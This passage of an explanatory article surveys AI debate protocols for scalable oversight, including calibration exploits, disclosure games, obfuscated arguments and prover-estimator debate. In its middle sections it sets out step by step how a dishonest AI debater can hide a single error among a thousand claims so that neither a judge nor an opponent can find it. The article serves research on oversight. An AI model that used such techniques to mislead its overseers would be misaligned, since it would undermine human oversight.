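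Passing a calibration test doesn't prove that the expert knows anything, either. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster with no knowledge of the process can produce calibrated forecasts, whatever happens. This is surprising because an adversary can defeat any fixed forecasting rule, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. The forecaster avoids this by choosing at random between nearby figures, with odds that depend on which figures have been too high or too low so far. The adversary must then decide on the weather without knowing which figure the forecaster will announce.

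Knowledge of individual cases lets an expert manipulate the judge. Someone who knows only that 30% of defendants are guilty can say "30%" every time and pass a calibration test, but the judge will acquit everyone. An expert who knows who is guilty can get the 60 convictions by choosing which cases receive the same forecast. Jain and Perchet therefore treat credibility and information separately, since an expert can be credible without being informed.

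Real tests also have to tolerate some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, calculated how a self-interested forecaster would use a small permitted error when the decision-maker trusts the forecasts. If the forecaster's payoff depends only on the announced figure, it does best by overstating high probabilities, understating low ones and staying calibrated in the middle. In the prosecutor's case, an average error of five percentage points is enough to raise convictions from 60 to 70 per 100. The expert says "50%" about 70 defendants, of whom 30, or 43%, are guilty. The error is about seven points for this group and zero for the 30 defendants called innocent, which averages to five. Feng and Tang note that ordinary neural networks show a similar pattern of errors, so a judge can't infer manipulation from the pattern alone.

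Jain and Perchet proved that a judge who trusts a calibrated expert will, in the long run, do at least as well as by repeating any single action. This guarantee is weak, because a judge can meet it without gaining anything from the expert. The judge who hears the prosecutor's evidence is right 70% of the time, and so is a judge who acquits everybody. It also doesn't help to ignore the forecasts' stated values and learn from experience which action works best. Against a common class of such learning methods, the expert can guarantee itself at least the persuasion payoff and sometimes more.

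### Changing the reward or the question

The quadratic penalties in the weather example suggest a better defence than a calibration test, which is to score the forecaster against a rival who knows the same facts. If both receive the difference in their scores, the rival can say 80% when the coarse forecaster says 60%, and gain 0.08 per day on average. An expert who blurs what they know therefore loses to an equally informed opponent. This defence doesn't work against the original prosecutor, who didn't blur anything. After the investigation, nobody in the courtroom knows more than that the defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so no opponent can state a better figure. The defence fails against the expert who admits a 10% risk for the same reason.

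Rewards without a threshold, like the one Kosoy proposed for debaters, remove the prosecutor's gain. If the prosecutor's reward were the judge's probability of guilt, the expected reward would be 30% with no investigation, with a perfect one, or with the one the prosecutor prefers. The preferred investigation would leave the judge at 50% for 60% of defendants and at zero for the rest. If the judge reasons correctly, evidence doesn't change the probability of guilt on average, so the prosecutor can't raise the expected reward by choosing the evidence cleverly.

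The linear reward works only if the expert cares about the reward and not about the decision that follows. Someone will decide whether to run the program or buy the shares, and that decision has a threshold, so an expert with a stake in it still has the prosecutor's incentive. The linear reward also gives the prosecutor no reason to choose a perfect investigation, because every investigation earns the same.

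Asking about the answer as a whole makes the ten admitted risks harder to hide. The expert could hide them before because it chose which questions the scoring rule applied to. Barnes and Christiano let debaters write subquestions and answer each other's, so the opponent can ask whether at least one of the ten points misleads. The true probability is 65%. If a dishonest expert repeats the 10% it gave each point, it loses about 0.89 nats on average relative to reporting 65%. If it says 65%, the judge learns that the answer is probably misleading.

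But an opponent can turn the same question against an honest answer. An answer with a hundred points, each 99% likely to be sound, has a 63% chance of containing at least one unsound point. The judge has to ask instead whether the flaws would change the conclusion and whether the rival answer has fewer of them. That means weighing two large arguments against each other, a difficulty recursion was supposed to avoid. The debate may also never reach the opponent's question. To be cautious in their tests, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which of the disputed objections the next round would examine.

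Letting the opponent choose all the evidence wouldn't solve the problem. If the defence alone picked the investigation, it would pick one that reveals nothing, and the judge would acquit all 30 guilty defendants. The judge would again be right 70% of the time, but the mistakes would now favour the defence.

### Assuming the worst about silence

If an expert already holds evidence and can only show or withhold it, the judge can force full disclosure by assuming that anything withheld is bad for the expert's case. Paul Milgrom showed this in 1981.

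Suppose an expert has proof of how likely its answer is to be sound, and the figure is equally likely to be 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% or 10%. If all experts stayed silent, the judge would assume the average, 50%, so experts with 90% or 70% would do better to show their proof. Once they do, the judge assumes an average of 30% for those who stay silent, so the expert with 50% shows its proof too. The judge then assumes 20% for silent experts, so the expert with 30% also shows its proof. Only the expert with 10% stays silent, so the judge can infer its figure.

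The argument fails if an honest expert might have no proof to disclose. Suppose half of all experts have none, and the judge can't tell which ones. Experts whose proof would put their answer at 30% or 10% can then stay silent, and the judge can't distinguish them from experts without proof. The judge will put a silent expert's answer at 41%, which is more than either would get by disclosing, while an expert whose proof supports 50% will still prefer to disclose it. Judges of AI systems are likely to be in this position, because they rarely know what a model has found out. Judges also need to be able to verify what an expert shows them.

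Scepticism about silence doesn't protect the judge from the other exploits. The expert who volunteers ten risks of 10% hasn't been silent. The prosecutor who reports every result has hidden nothing, and didn't know who was guilty when choosing the investigation, so the judge can't infer anything about a particular defendant from that choice.

A judge can also read too much into disclosure. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) considers a defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10:00 p.m. A surveillance video shows the defendant in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video is only modest evidence of innocence, because a fast driver could have reached the shop in time. But the jury may also wonder what sort of defendant would present it, since a careful robber might have walked past the camera on purpose.

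Suppose innocent defendants withhold the video because they fear it will look like a planned alibi, while guilty ones present it because they expect it to help. If the jury believes that only innocent defendants would present it, seeing it will make the jury more confident that a guilty defendant is innocent. Everyone reasons correctly from beliefs a rational person could hold, but their beliefs about each other don't match. Bull and Watson found that the possible harm from such a mismatch exceeds the possible benefit of the evidence when defendants know much more than the evidence reveals. They use this to explain why American courts may exclude relevant evidence that could mislead a jury.

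Their remedy throws away true information, and it depends on a worst case that may be rare. But they also found a milder rule for cases with more than one document: a court should sometimes admit several documents only as a bundle. A debate protocol could likewise require an expert to present either all the risks it knows of, together with their combined probability, or none of them. The judge would then see the combined figure of 65% next to the ten figures of 10%.

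### Adding a second persuader

Competition protects the judge from the prosecutor better than scepticism does. Suppose the defence can run its own investigation after the prosecutor's. It will re-examine the 60 incriminated defendants with a test that separates the guilty from the innocent, because this reduces the convictions from 60 to 30. The prosecutor can't make the evidence vague again, since more evidence never makes a known fact uncertain. When the two sides have directly opposed interests, the only stable outcome is that the judge learns the truth in every case.

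Gentzkow and Kamenica generalised this in 2017. They found that adding persuaders, or making their interests more opposed, cannot reduce the information revealed, as long as each persuader can add any information to what the others reveal. This is a strong argument for debate over consultancy, and it doesn't require either side to be honest.

The proviso is demanding, because if the defence's test could identify only half of the innocent people, the judge would still convict 45 defendants, 15 of them innocent. In a real debate, the experts have only the arguments that the facts allow and limited time to make them, so they can't design any investigation they like. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, for example, a false side with a few strong pieces of evidence leads until the true side has had enough turns. Heckett and Conitzer (2025) consider experts of this sort in *Designing Rules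 for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. Each expert has verifiable arguments and wants only to win. An uninformed judge has to fix the rule for picking the winner before hearing the arguments, and Heckett and Conitzer ask which rule would make the better option prevail.

In the answer with ten admitted risks, the rival would have to find out which points actually mislead. If it can check only three of them, it has a 27% chance of finding a flaw. If it finds none, the judge's probability that the whole answer is sound rises from 35% to 48%. The rival has then made the dishonest expert's case look better, although the answer is still more likely than not to mislead.

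## What if neither expert can locate the flaw?

With enough time, the rival who checked three of the ten points could check the other seven. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a dishonest strategy that works even when the opponent has far more time than that. The dishonest debater makes what they call an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument with very few errors, built so that neither side can find them. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being the mistake.

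Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with a thousand steps, one of them false. The honest debater can't tell which one, and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. In a second debate, an honest debater presents a sound argument of the same length, and a dishonest critic insists that it contains an error but can't say where. The critic also gives each step 99.9%. In both debates, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who defends it, and another who doubts it without pointing to a flaw. If the judge checks 50 steps at random, all 50 will be true in the sound argument, and there is a 95% chance that all 50 will be true in the flawed one.

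The dishonest debater wins if the judge accepts arguments without a known flaw, and forces a draw if the judge gives neither side the win. In their safety case, UK AISI stress the danger of a forced draw.

Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate well might take more computation than real debaters have. The first proofs about debate avoided this problem by assuming that debaters could compute anything. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this problem deliberately, in ordinary English, and make it look like honest argument.

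### The first cases

Barnes ran into this problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that without friction the jets would reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its water squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong, but couldn't say which step was wrong.

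A judge might still prefer the argument about perpetual motion because it is simpler. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that preference, because the judge would again have to weigh two large arguments instead of deciding one small claim.

They also worked out a numerical version. In Demski's example of the long list, the opponent could always tell which half had the wrong total. Suppose instead that the debaters must count how many items in a large range meet some condition, and can count exactly only in small ranges. For larger ranges they have only estimates, except that they know the whole range contains 5,000 such items. The dishonest debater claims 5,008. It estimates the two halves at 2,490 and 2,506. These add up to 4,996, which is 12 short of its claim, so it adds six to each and claims 2,496 and 2,512.

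The honest debater has the same estimates and can't tell which half's count is too high, so it has to dispute one at random. On average, each half's count is four too high, each quarter's is two too high, and so on. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small ranges with about eight extra items among them. If the estimates are good, the honest debater has less than a 1% chance of ending on a range where the claim is wrong.

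### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has publicly identified. A computer can still quickly show that the number is not prime, because some tests detect composite numbers without finding their factors.

Suppose the debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs such a test and gives a proof that the test is reliable, consisting of a lemma and an argument that the lemma implies the test's correctness. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and makes two claims:

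1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*.

In the version that *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes, the dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors of *X* into many intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. With a thousand intervals, at least 998 of these claims are true. At least one is false, but if *X* is well chosen, neither debater has any idea which. If the opponent disputes one, the dishonest debater divides that interval again. An honest debater who always knew which claim to dispute could keep narrowing the range and would find a factor after about a thousand correct choices.

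The honest debater can say that the claims can't all be true, because its own test shows that a factor exists. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof behind the test: some step must be wrong, though it doesn't know which. The rule for dependent claims doesn't settle the dispute. It lets the honest debater say that the second claim is false if the first is true, but the honest debater bases this on the proof that the dishonest debater rejects.

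Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. Checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, and the honest debater could probably convince the judge of that. If a critic then found no mistake in the proof, the judge could infer that there probably isn't one, while a failure to find a factor would mean very little. The proof is also fairly short, as Barnes acknowledged to Filan, so a judge might have someone check all of it. A real problem arises when the honest argument is too long to check and the judge can't tell how hard its errors would be to find.

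### Spreading one error over a thousand claims

A dishonest debater can use a construction from formal logic to hide an error as thoroughly as it likes. To establish a false claim *F*, it picks a statement *A* that neither debater can settle and that both consider about 50% likely, such as "the number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is even." It then claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F* ("if *A* is true, then *F* is true"), which together imply *F*.

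Exactly one of the two claims is false. If *A* is true, then *A* ⇒ *F* is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, then *A* ⇒ *F* is true, because logicians count an "if–then" statement as true whenever its first part is false.

The dishonest debater now splits each claim again, using two more unsettled statements, *B* and *C*. It supports *A* by claiming *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. It supports *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way, with *C* in place of *B*. This gives four claims, and again exactly one is false:

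| *A* | The other statement that matters | The only false claim | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* | 25% |
| false | *B* is false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | 25% |
| true | *C* is true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | 25% |
| true | *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | 25% |

The trick works on any claim *P*. The debater picks a new unsettled statement *Q* and replaces *P* with *Q* ⇒ *P* and (*Q* ⇒ *P*) ⇒ *P*. If *P* is true, both replacements are true. If *P* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on *Q*. Each round therefore doubles the number of claims without adding another false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, each with about a 0.1% chance of being the false one. A recursive debate examines only one of them, and the opponent has to guess at every split, so the opponent finds the false claim in about one debate in a thousand.

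A judge would be suspicious of an argument about icebergs that relied on the number of primes. For real questions, Barnes and Christiano therefore suggested that the dishonest debater pick a relevant subclaim that sounds like something an honest debater would say. The subclaim should be probably true if the dishonest answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then supports each of those points with new subclaims chosen the same way. Whenever a subclaim is false, the debater gains a falsehood to build on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough falsehoods to make the rest of the argument easy.

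### The evidence from physics

Barnes and Christiano wrote arguments of this sort for three physics problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, the method worked for every physics question they were studying. Each argument was a tree, in which answers to smaller questions supported the answer to a larger one. At the early branches, they saw no sign of which half contained the mistake, and they knew of no easier way to find it than to check every node.

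They also wrote out parts of two honest arguments for comparison, and these were long and delicate too. One had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree complete. Its final claims included the disagreement, between nearly 100% and 96%, that would require a judge to be about 99% sure. The other had more than 20 nodes, and only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of the nodes, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces acting on the iceberg.

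This is thin evidence for such a general conclusion. It comes from one team with a small group of regular debaters, and Barnes told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works. The team had devised some arguments and judged that someone with practice could get good at producing them. Barnes could sometimes tell that an argument about mechanics was suspicious, because an argument about energy would usually be simpler. She didn't think she could do this in quantum physics, where she had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

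A commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball problem had doubted every step equally, as would someone who knew only that the conclusion was false, and asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. The reply was that nobody had tested this systematically and that such experiments would be welcome, but that even a negative result with people would settle little, because people might be naturally bad at a strategy that AI models could use well. Shah (2021), in *[AN #132]: Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, was unsure whether the problem would matter in practice, and thought that general techniques for making models robust might deal with it.

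### Can a judge recognise these arguments?

Barnes and Christiano argued that a judge can't reject obfuscated arguments just because they don't reflect how anyone would actually reach the conclusion, since honest arguments often don't either. An expert may see the answer at once through a trick or an instinct, but then has to justify the instinct to a layperson or make a much longer argument that doesn't rely on it.

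A judge who rejected every *conjunctive* argument, meaning one in which every step has to be true for the conclusion to hold, would reject many sound arguments along with the obfuscated ones, because the honest arguments were fairly conjunctive too.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this fragility hinders a judge. Suppose an expert says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support its claim. If it says that 66 do, and the claim is false, at least 17 of the 66 must be unsound, and checking one at random exposes an error about a quarter of the time. If it says that only 50 do, a single unsound paper could overturn the majority, and checking one at random might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

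They also proved that no protocol can avoid this problem if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for verdicts. Suppose an argument splits each claim into two that must both be true, and does this ten times, leaving 1,024 final claims. To be right 90% of the time, the judge's side needs verdicts on at least 820 of them, even with an honest expert's help. This strongly supports Barnes and Christiano's pessimism about conjunctive arguments, though the proof doesn't cover experts who can locate errors without human verdicts. Some newer protocols are designed to make fragile arguments fail, even sound ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this by saying that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right.

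A third proposal was to let the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano's side agreed that this was the obvious next step, but the honest debater has to convince a judge who lacks its experience. A physicist may feel, from working on similar problems, that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. A judge who hasn't solved those problems can't check that feeling, and a dishonest debater can claim to feel that a sound argument will get messy.

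*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post from June 2024, explores a more concrete test. In the factoring debate, the opponent could multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of the dishonest debater which intervals contain factors of the product. The opponent knows the factors, so it can expose a copy that only pretends to know them. The test requires that the opponent can create problems together with their solutions, and that the copy can't distinguish these problems from the real ones.

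Such problems aren't always available. For example, solving one of the puzzles that secure Bitcoin means finding an input that a scrambling function turns into a particular kind of output, and inventing such a puzzle with a known solution is just as hard as solving one. A commenter also pointed out that the copy could answer "I don't know." The reply was that this would count against the debater only if the two problems were known to be about equally hard, and that nobody had found a good way to formalise this.

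Another commenter hoped that obfuscated arguments are possible only in special circumstances, because a debater has to spread the chance of error over many claims. That is easy with prime factors but may often be hard, and perhaps recognisably so. The reply was that weak versions are common. For example, anyone asked for the best plan can offer the best one found so far, knowing that more work would turn up a better one. An opponent with more time can usually win those debates. Factoring is harder for the opponent because there is little useful partial progress towards finding a factor, so extra time may not help. How many real questions resemble factoring in this way is still unclear.

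### What debate can still verify

If debaters can't find the errors in a large argument, the judge can trust it only when checking random parts would expose a fatal flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that this limits the judge to arguments that are short enough to write out and check in full, or robust enough that the conclusion still holds if a few steps are wrong.

Debate may add little when the argument is short, because both sides could write out everything they rely on and a model trained to imitate a human judge could read every step. A commenter suggested a similar protocol, in which the debaters exchange complete written arguments and then quote unsupported passages from each other's text. The reply was that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but it limits debate to arguments the debaters have time to write.

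In the early theory, debaters could compute anything, so a judge could settle a question by following one path through an argument with more steps than anyone could write down. Barnes and Christiano wrote that with realistic debaters, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have enough computing power to verify. Debate still has some value, because those debaters can verify arguments far too long for an unaided person, but Barnes told Filan that the problem makes debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping."

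The restriction matters because experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something that they could not prove to a layperson in any reasonable time. They reason in a few steps, using concepts they trust from long experience. A trained model may be in the same position if it relies on a rule of thumb that worked throughout its training. In a debate, it could claim that the rule did well on the first half of the training data and on the second half, and challenge its opponent to dispute whichever claim is false. But neither debater will have a record of how the rule did on each example, so neither can tell which half to dispute. Barnes and Christiano thought that such knowledge needs a different approach, one that gives people grounds to trust what a model has learned from data without having it defend each conclusion in a debate.

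## Which protocols provably make honesty the best strategy?

Proving that honesty wins requires exact assumptions about what each debater can compute and how the judge decides. Early proofs assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so obfuscated arguments posed no problem. Later proofs assume less powerful debaters, but their protocols cover fewer questions or reject some sound arguments.

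### Human judgment as an oracle

All of these proofs represent human judgment as an *oracle*, which answers yes-or-no questions without revealing how it works. Both the judge and the debaters can use it. Each question the judge asks represents some of a person's time, so a good protocol requires few questions from the judge. For the debaters, the oracle represents their own ability to predict what people would say, and they may lie about those predictions. The basic model also assumes that the oracle is always right, although people make mistakes.

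Human judgment is a black box, so some of the most famous results about untrustworthy provers don't apply to it. One of these shows that a weak verifier can check enormously long computations by questioning a single prover. Its proof turns the computation into algebra, which requires the computation's code, and nobody has the code for human judgment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on doubly-efficient debate that the result is false when the computation includes a black box. Complexity theorists say that a result *relativizes* if it still holds when computations can query a black box, which they call an oracle. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, researchers turned to debate largely because adding a second, competing prover restores this property.

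The proofs also use *complexity classes*, which group questions by the resources needed to answer them. If *n* is the length of the question, "polynomial" growth means growth like *n*² or *n*³, and "exponential" growth means growth like 2ⁿ. When *n* is 100, *n*³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

- *P* contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- *NP* contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with a sudoku.
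- *PSPACE* contains those it can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns.
- *NEXP* contains those with a solution that may be exponentially long and may take exponentially long to check.

Each class contains all the ones before it.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

In the model of Irving and colleagues, a judge working alone can settle questions in P, and a judge who hears one expert can settle questions in NP. If two debaters take turns for a polynomial number of rounds, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. The first debater wins under optimal play if

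∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, one debater can open with a statement that leaves them an answer to whatever the opponent replies, and so on until the judge *H* accepts. Theorists already knew that every PSPACE question can be written in this form, so the debater with the right answer always has a winning strategy.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. The debaters keep halving the range, as with Demski's long list, and the opponent points out which half has a false total. After 100 splits, the range has shrunk from about 10³⁰ numbers to one, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

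But the opponent has to know the true count in each half to choose the right half. For this reason, Irving and colleagues called their theorem an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. Ordinary debate can't go beyond PSPACE because, as Barnes and colleagues explain, anyone with enough memory for one transcript could find the best play by trying every continuation and backtracking.

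Cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, because the copies' answers work like a document that the debater fixed at the start. This document can be exponentially long because nobody has to write it down, and the judge reads only the few lines that the debaters quote. But the honest debater now has to find an error in a document of that size and predict how the copies will answer.

### Arguments written out in full

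Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If solving a problem takes *T* steps, the honest debater in their protocols needs about *T* log *T* steps, even when the dishonest one has unlimited computation. The judge consults the oracle a fixed number of times, however large *T* is.

The simplest version has three moves:

1. The first debater writes out the whole argument.
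2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and the earlier steps it relies on, and decides the debate on whether the step is right.

If preparing and justifying a legal contract takes a million steps, the honest debater does on the order of 20 million steps of work, and a person judges one of the steps. An obfuscated argument fails because the honest opponent can go through every step until it finds the error. This requires the first debater to write out everything in a form that people could check if they had enough time.

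People also disagree with each other, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to an oracle that answers at random, as if each question went to a randomly chosen person. At each step, the first debater states the probability of a yes. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the answer, so neither can control it. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and have the judge poll people about that step. For example, a debater reviewing research on caffeine and learning says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If the opponent objects, human raters assess the study, and the debater wins if close to 75% of them find the flaw.

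This works only if small errors in the stated probabilities don't add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer is off by less than *K*δ, for some modest number *K*. Computing an average over a population meets this condition, but computing whether an odd number of people would say yes doesn't, because one changed answer reverses the result.

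The number of human judgments grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument. Even if *K* is 1, under the published rules the judge must detect an error of one part in 600, which takes about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Better constants may be possible, but as it stands the theorem shows how the number of judgments grows without giving a practical procedure.

### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

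Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursion in 2025 with a protocol for debaters who can't locate every error. One debater, the *prover*, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, but doesn't have to identify which one is false.

The protocol has *d* rounds of decomposition and a setting ρ, which is greater than 1 and limits how delicate an argument may be. A debate goes as follows:

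1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The protocol makes a random draw with that probability. The prover receives 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too low, too high or about right, and presents its subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
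4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the main claim would then be true. It compares this result with the estimator's earlier figure.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues on it. The estimator's probability for that subclaim becomes the next figure to test.
6. When the decomposition ends, human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

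The prover's payoff from each comparison is

ρ^(−*k*) × *s* × (*m* − *p*)

Here *k* is the number of rounds of decomposition remaining, including the current one, so *k* is 0 for the final human judgment. The estimator's earlier figure is *p*, and *m* is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The prover's accusation, *s*, is +1 for "too low," −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right." The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so a later correction can outweigh everything the estimator gained by lying earlier.

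Suppose six of nine studies support a drug, and an honest prover claims that most of them do. There is one round of decomposition, and ρ is 3. The estimator can be honest, or it can start by giving the claim only a 10% chance. If it starts with 10%, it can then tell the truth about the studies, which contradicts its own estimate. Or it can stay consistent by saying there is a 90% chance that some two of the six supporting studies are flawed, which leaves each of the six with a 70% chance of being sound.

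| Estimator's strategy | Prover's opening payoff | From the consistency check | From the human judgment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Says 10%, then tells the truth about the studies | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Says 10%, then gives each supporting study 70% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The estimator loses more by lying in either way than by being honest. The first lie saves it 0.10, but it then loses 0.30.

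Suppose a dishonest prover hides one error among 1,024 steps by splitting its claim in two ten times. The estimator correctly gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true. It reports that exactly one of the first two subclaims is false and gives each a 50% chance of being true. It gives 75% to each subclaim of the next split, and ends at 99.9% for a single step. These estimates are consistent with each other, so the consistency checks gain the prover nothing on average. The prover can only pick a step blindly, and 99.9% is the correct estimate for a step picked that way, so the expected payoff from the human judgment is zero. The prover would have done better to answer truthfully and collect the opening payoff.

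### What stability rules out

The honest prover's guarantee depends on *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most ε in each subclaim's probability changes the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. The argument from nine studies has a ρ of 3, because at least two of the six supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. An argument that needs all *q* of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of *q*.

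A sound argument with 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, can be split in half ten times. Each split has a ρ of 2, but suppose the designers set ρ at 1.5. An honest prover then earns 0.012 against an honest estimator. A dishonest estimator can reduce this to 0.001 by repeating the figures from the obfuscated argument, from 0% up to 99.9%. Setting ρ at 2 would restore the guarantee, but the guaranteed payoff would be only 1/2,048. Telling an honest prover from a dishonest one would also take thousands of debates, so the designers might as well check random steps.

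The protocol can therefore reject a true answer when the prover has only unstable arguments for it, but this doesn't help a dishonest prover. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) adds that a stable argument always exists when enough independent pieces of evidence support the truth. The judge would still need some reason to believe the evidence is independent.

In a comment on their post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. She pointed out that a judge could always be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she and Christiano had described was how to tell which of those arguments are sound. The new protocol doesn't do that, though it does establish which arguments a judge can safely keep.

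### An average guarantee for a leader and a follower

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for every prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average payoff to at most

P(prover's answer is right) / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is a small margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. An honest prover with stable arguments can secure 1/ρ^(*d*+1), so answering falsely lowers the average. In principle, developers could tell from the prover's average payoff whether training had worked.

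The average covers all the training questions, so the prover may still lie successfully on some of them. In the proof, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. The result is a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover does as well as possible given that the estimator will respond in the best way. Because an estimator that does well against one prover may do badly against another, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

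Their proof shows that a good estimator exists but not how to get one. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting any error that the prover could detect, and each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find the same strategy without those answers. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With nine subclaims, this factor is about 1.2 billion.

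The estimator must also have access to whatever the prover knows. If the dishonest prover in the earlier example knew which of the 1,024 steps was false and the estimator did not, the prover could lead the debate to that step, say that 99.9% was too high and gain almost a full point. Irving acknowledged in the comments on the 2025 post that the argument fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model.

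The conditions on the questions are strict too. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, the theorem guarantees that the prover answers more than 95% of questions correctly only if at most about 2.4 questions in a million lack stable arguments, and at most the same number include a subclaim of its own that the prover can't judge. The limits are this low because the prover gains only 1/4,096 per question from honesty, so a few large losses could cancel the benefit.

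The proof originally defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by limiting the change in each subclaim's overall probability instead. They joined the paper for its corrected version of July 2026.

### Sampling the evidence

Li and colleagues then found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If a few false subclaims could too easily overturn the conclusion, the opponent can show this, and the prover loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that one. After *d* rounds, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover wins if its answer was right.

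In their example of the 99 papers, a prover who falsely claims the support of 66 must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so one random check finds an error about a quarter of the time. Ten random checks find at least one error about 95% of the time, and the opponent doesn't need to know beforehand where the errors are.

If the prover instead claims only 50 papers, the opponent would have to check 48 of them for a 95% chance of finding a single error, and all 50 to be certain. Under the protocol, the opponent doesn't have to do this, because it can point out that the claim is too sensitive.

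Li and colleagues measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*. A *block* is a set of subclaims that would overturn the conclusion if the prover's answers to all of them were wrong. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every block add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ

The opponent picks each subclaim with probability *t*ᵢ/ρ. If the conclusion is false, the prover's wrong answers form a block, so their weights *t*ᵢ add up to at least 1. The opponent therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. ρ is also the stability measure in prover-estimator debate.

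| Prover's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance of picking an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 99 papers support the claim | 41 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| The drug is safe, and 66 of 99 papers find that it works | 1 (safety) or 17 (papers) | 4.9 | at least 20% |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 steps of a proof are correct | 1 | 99 | 1% |

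The argument about the safe drug shows why the weights matter. Uniform sampling would pick the safety claim only once in 67 tries on average, even though an error in that claim is enough to defeat the argument. The best weights are 1 for the safety claim and 1/17 for each paper, so the opponent examines the safety claim about a fifth of the time.

### What honesty costs the judge

Each round of recursion multiplies the difficulty. If every round has a sensitivity of at most ρ, a false answer loses a single debate with probability at least

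ρ^(−*d*)

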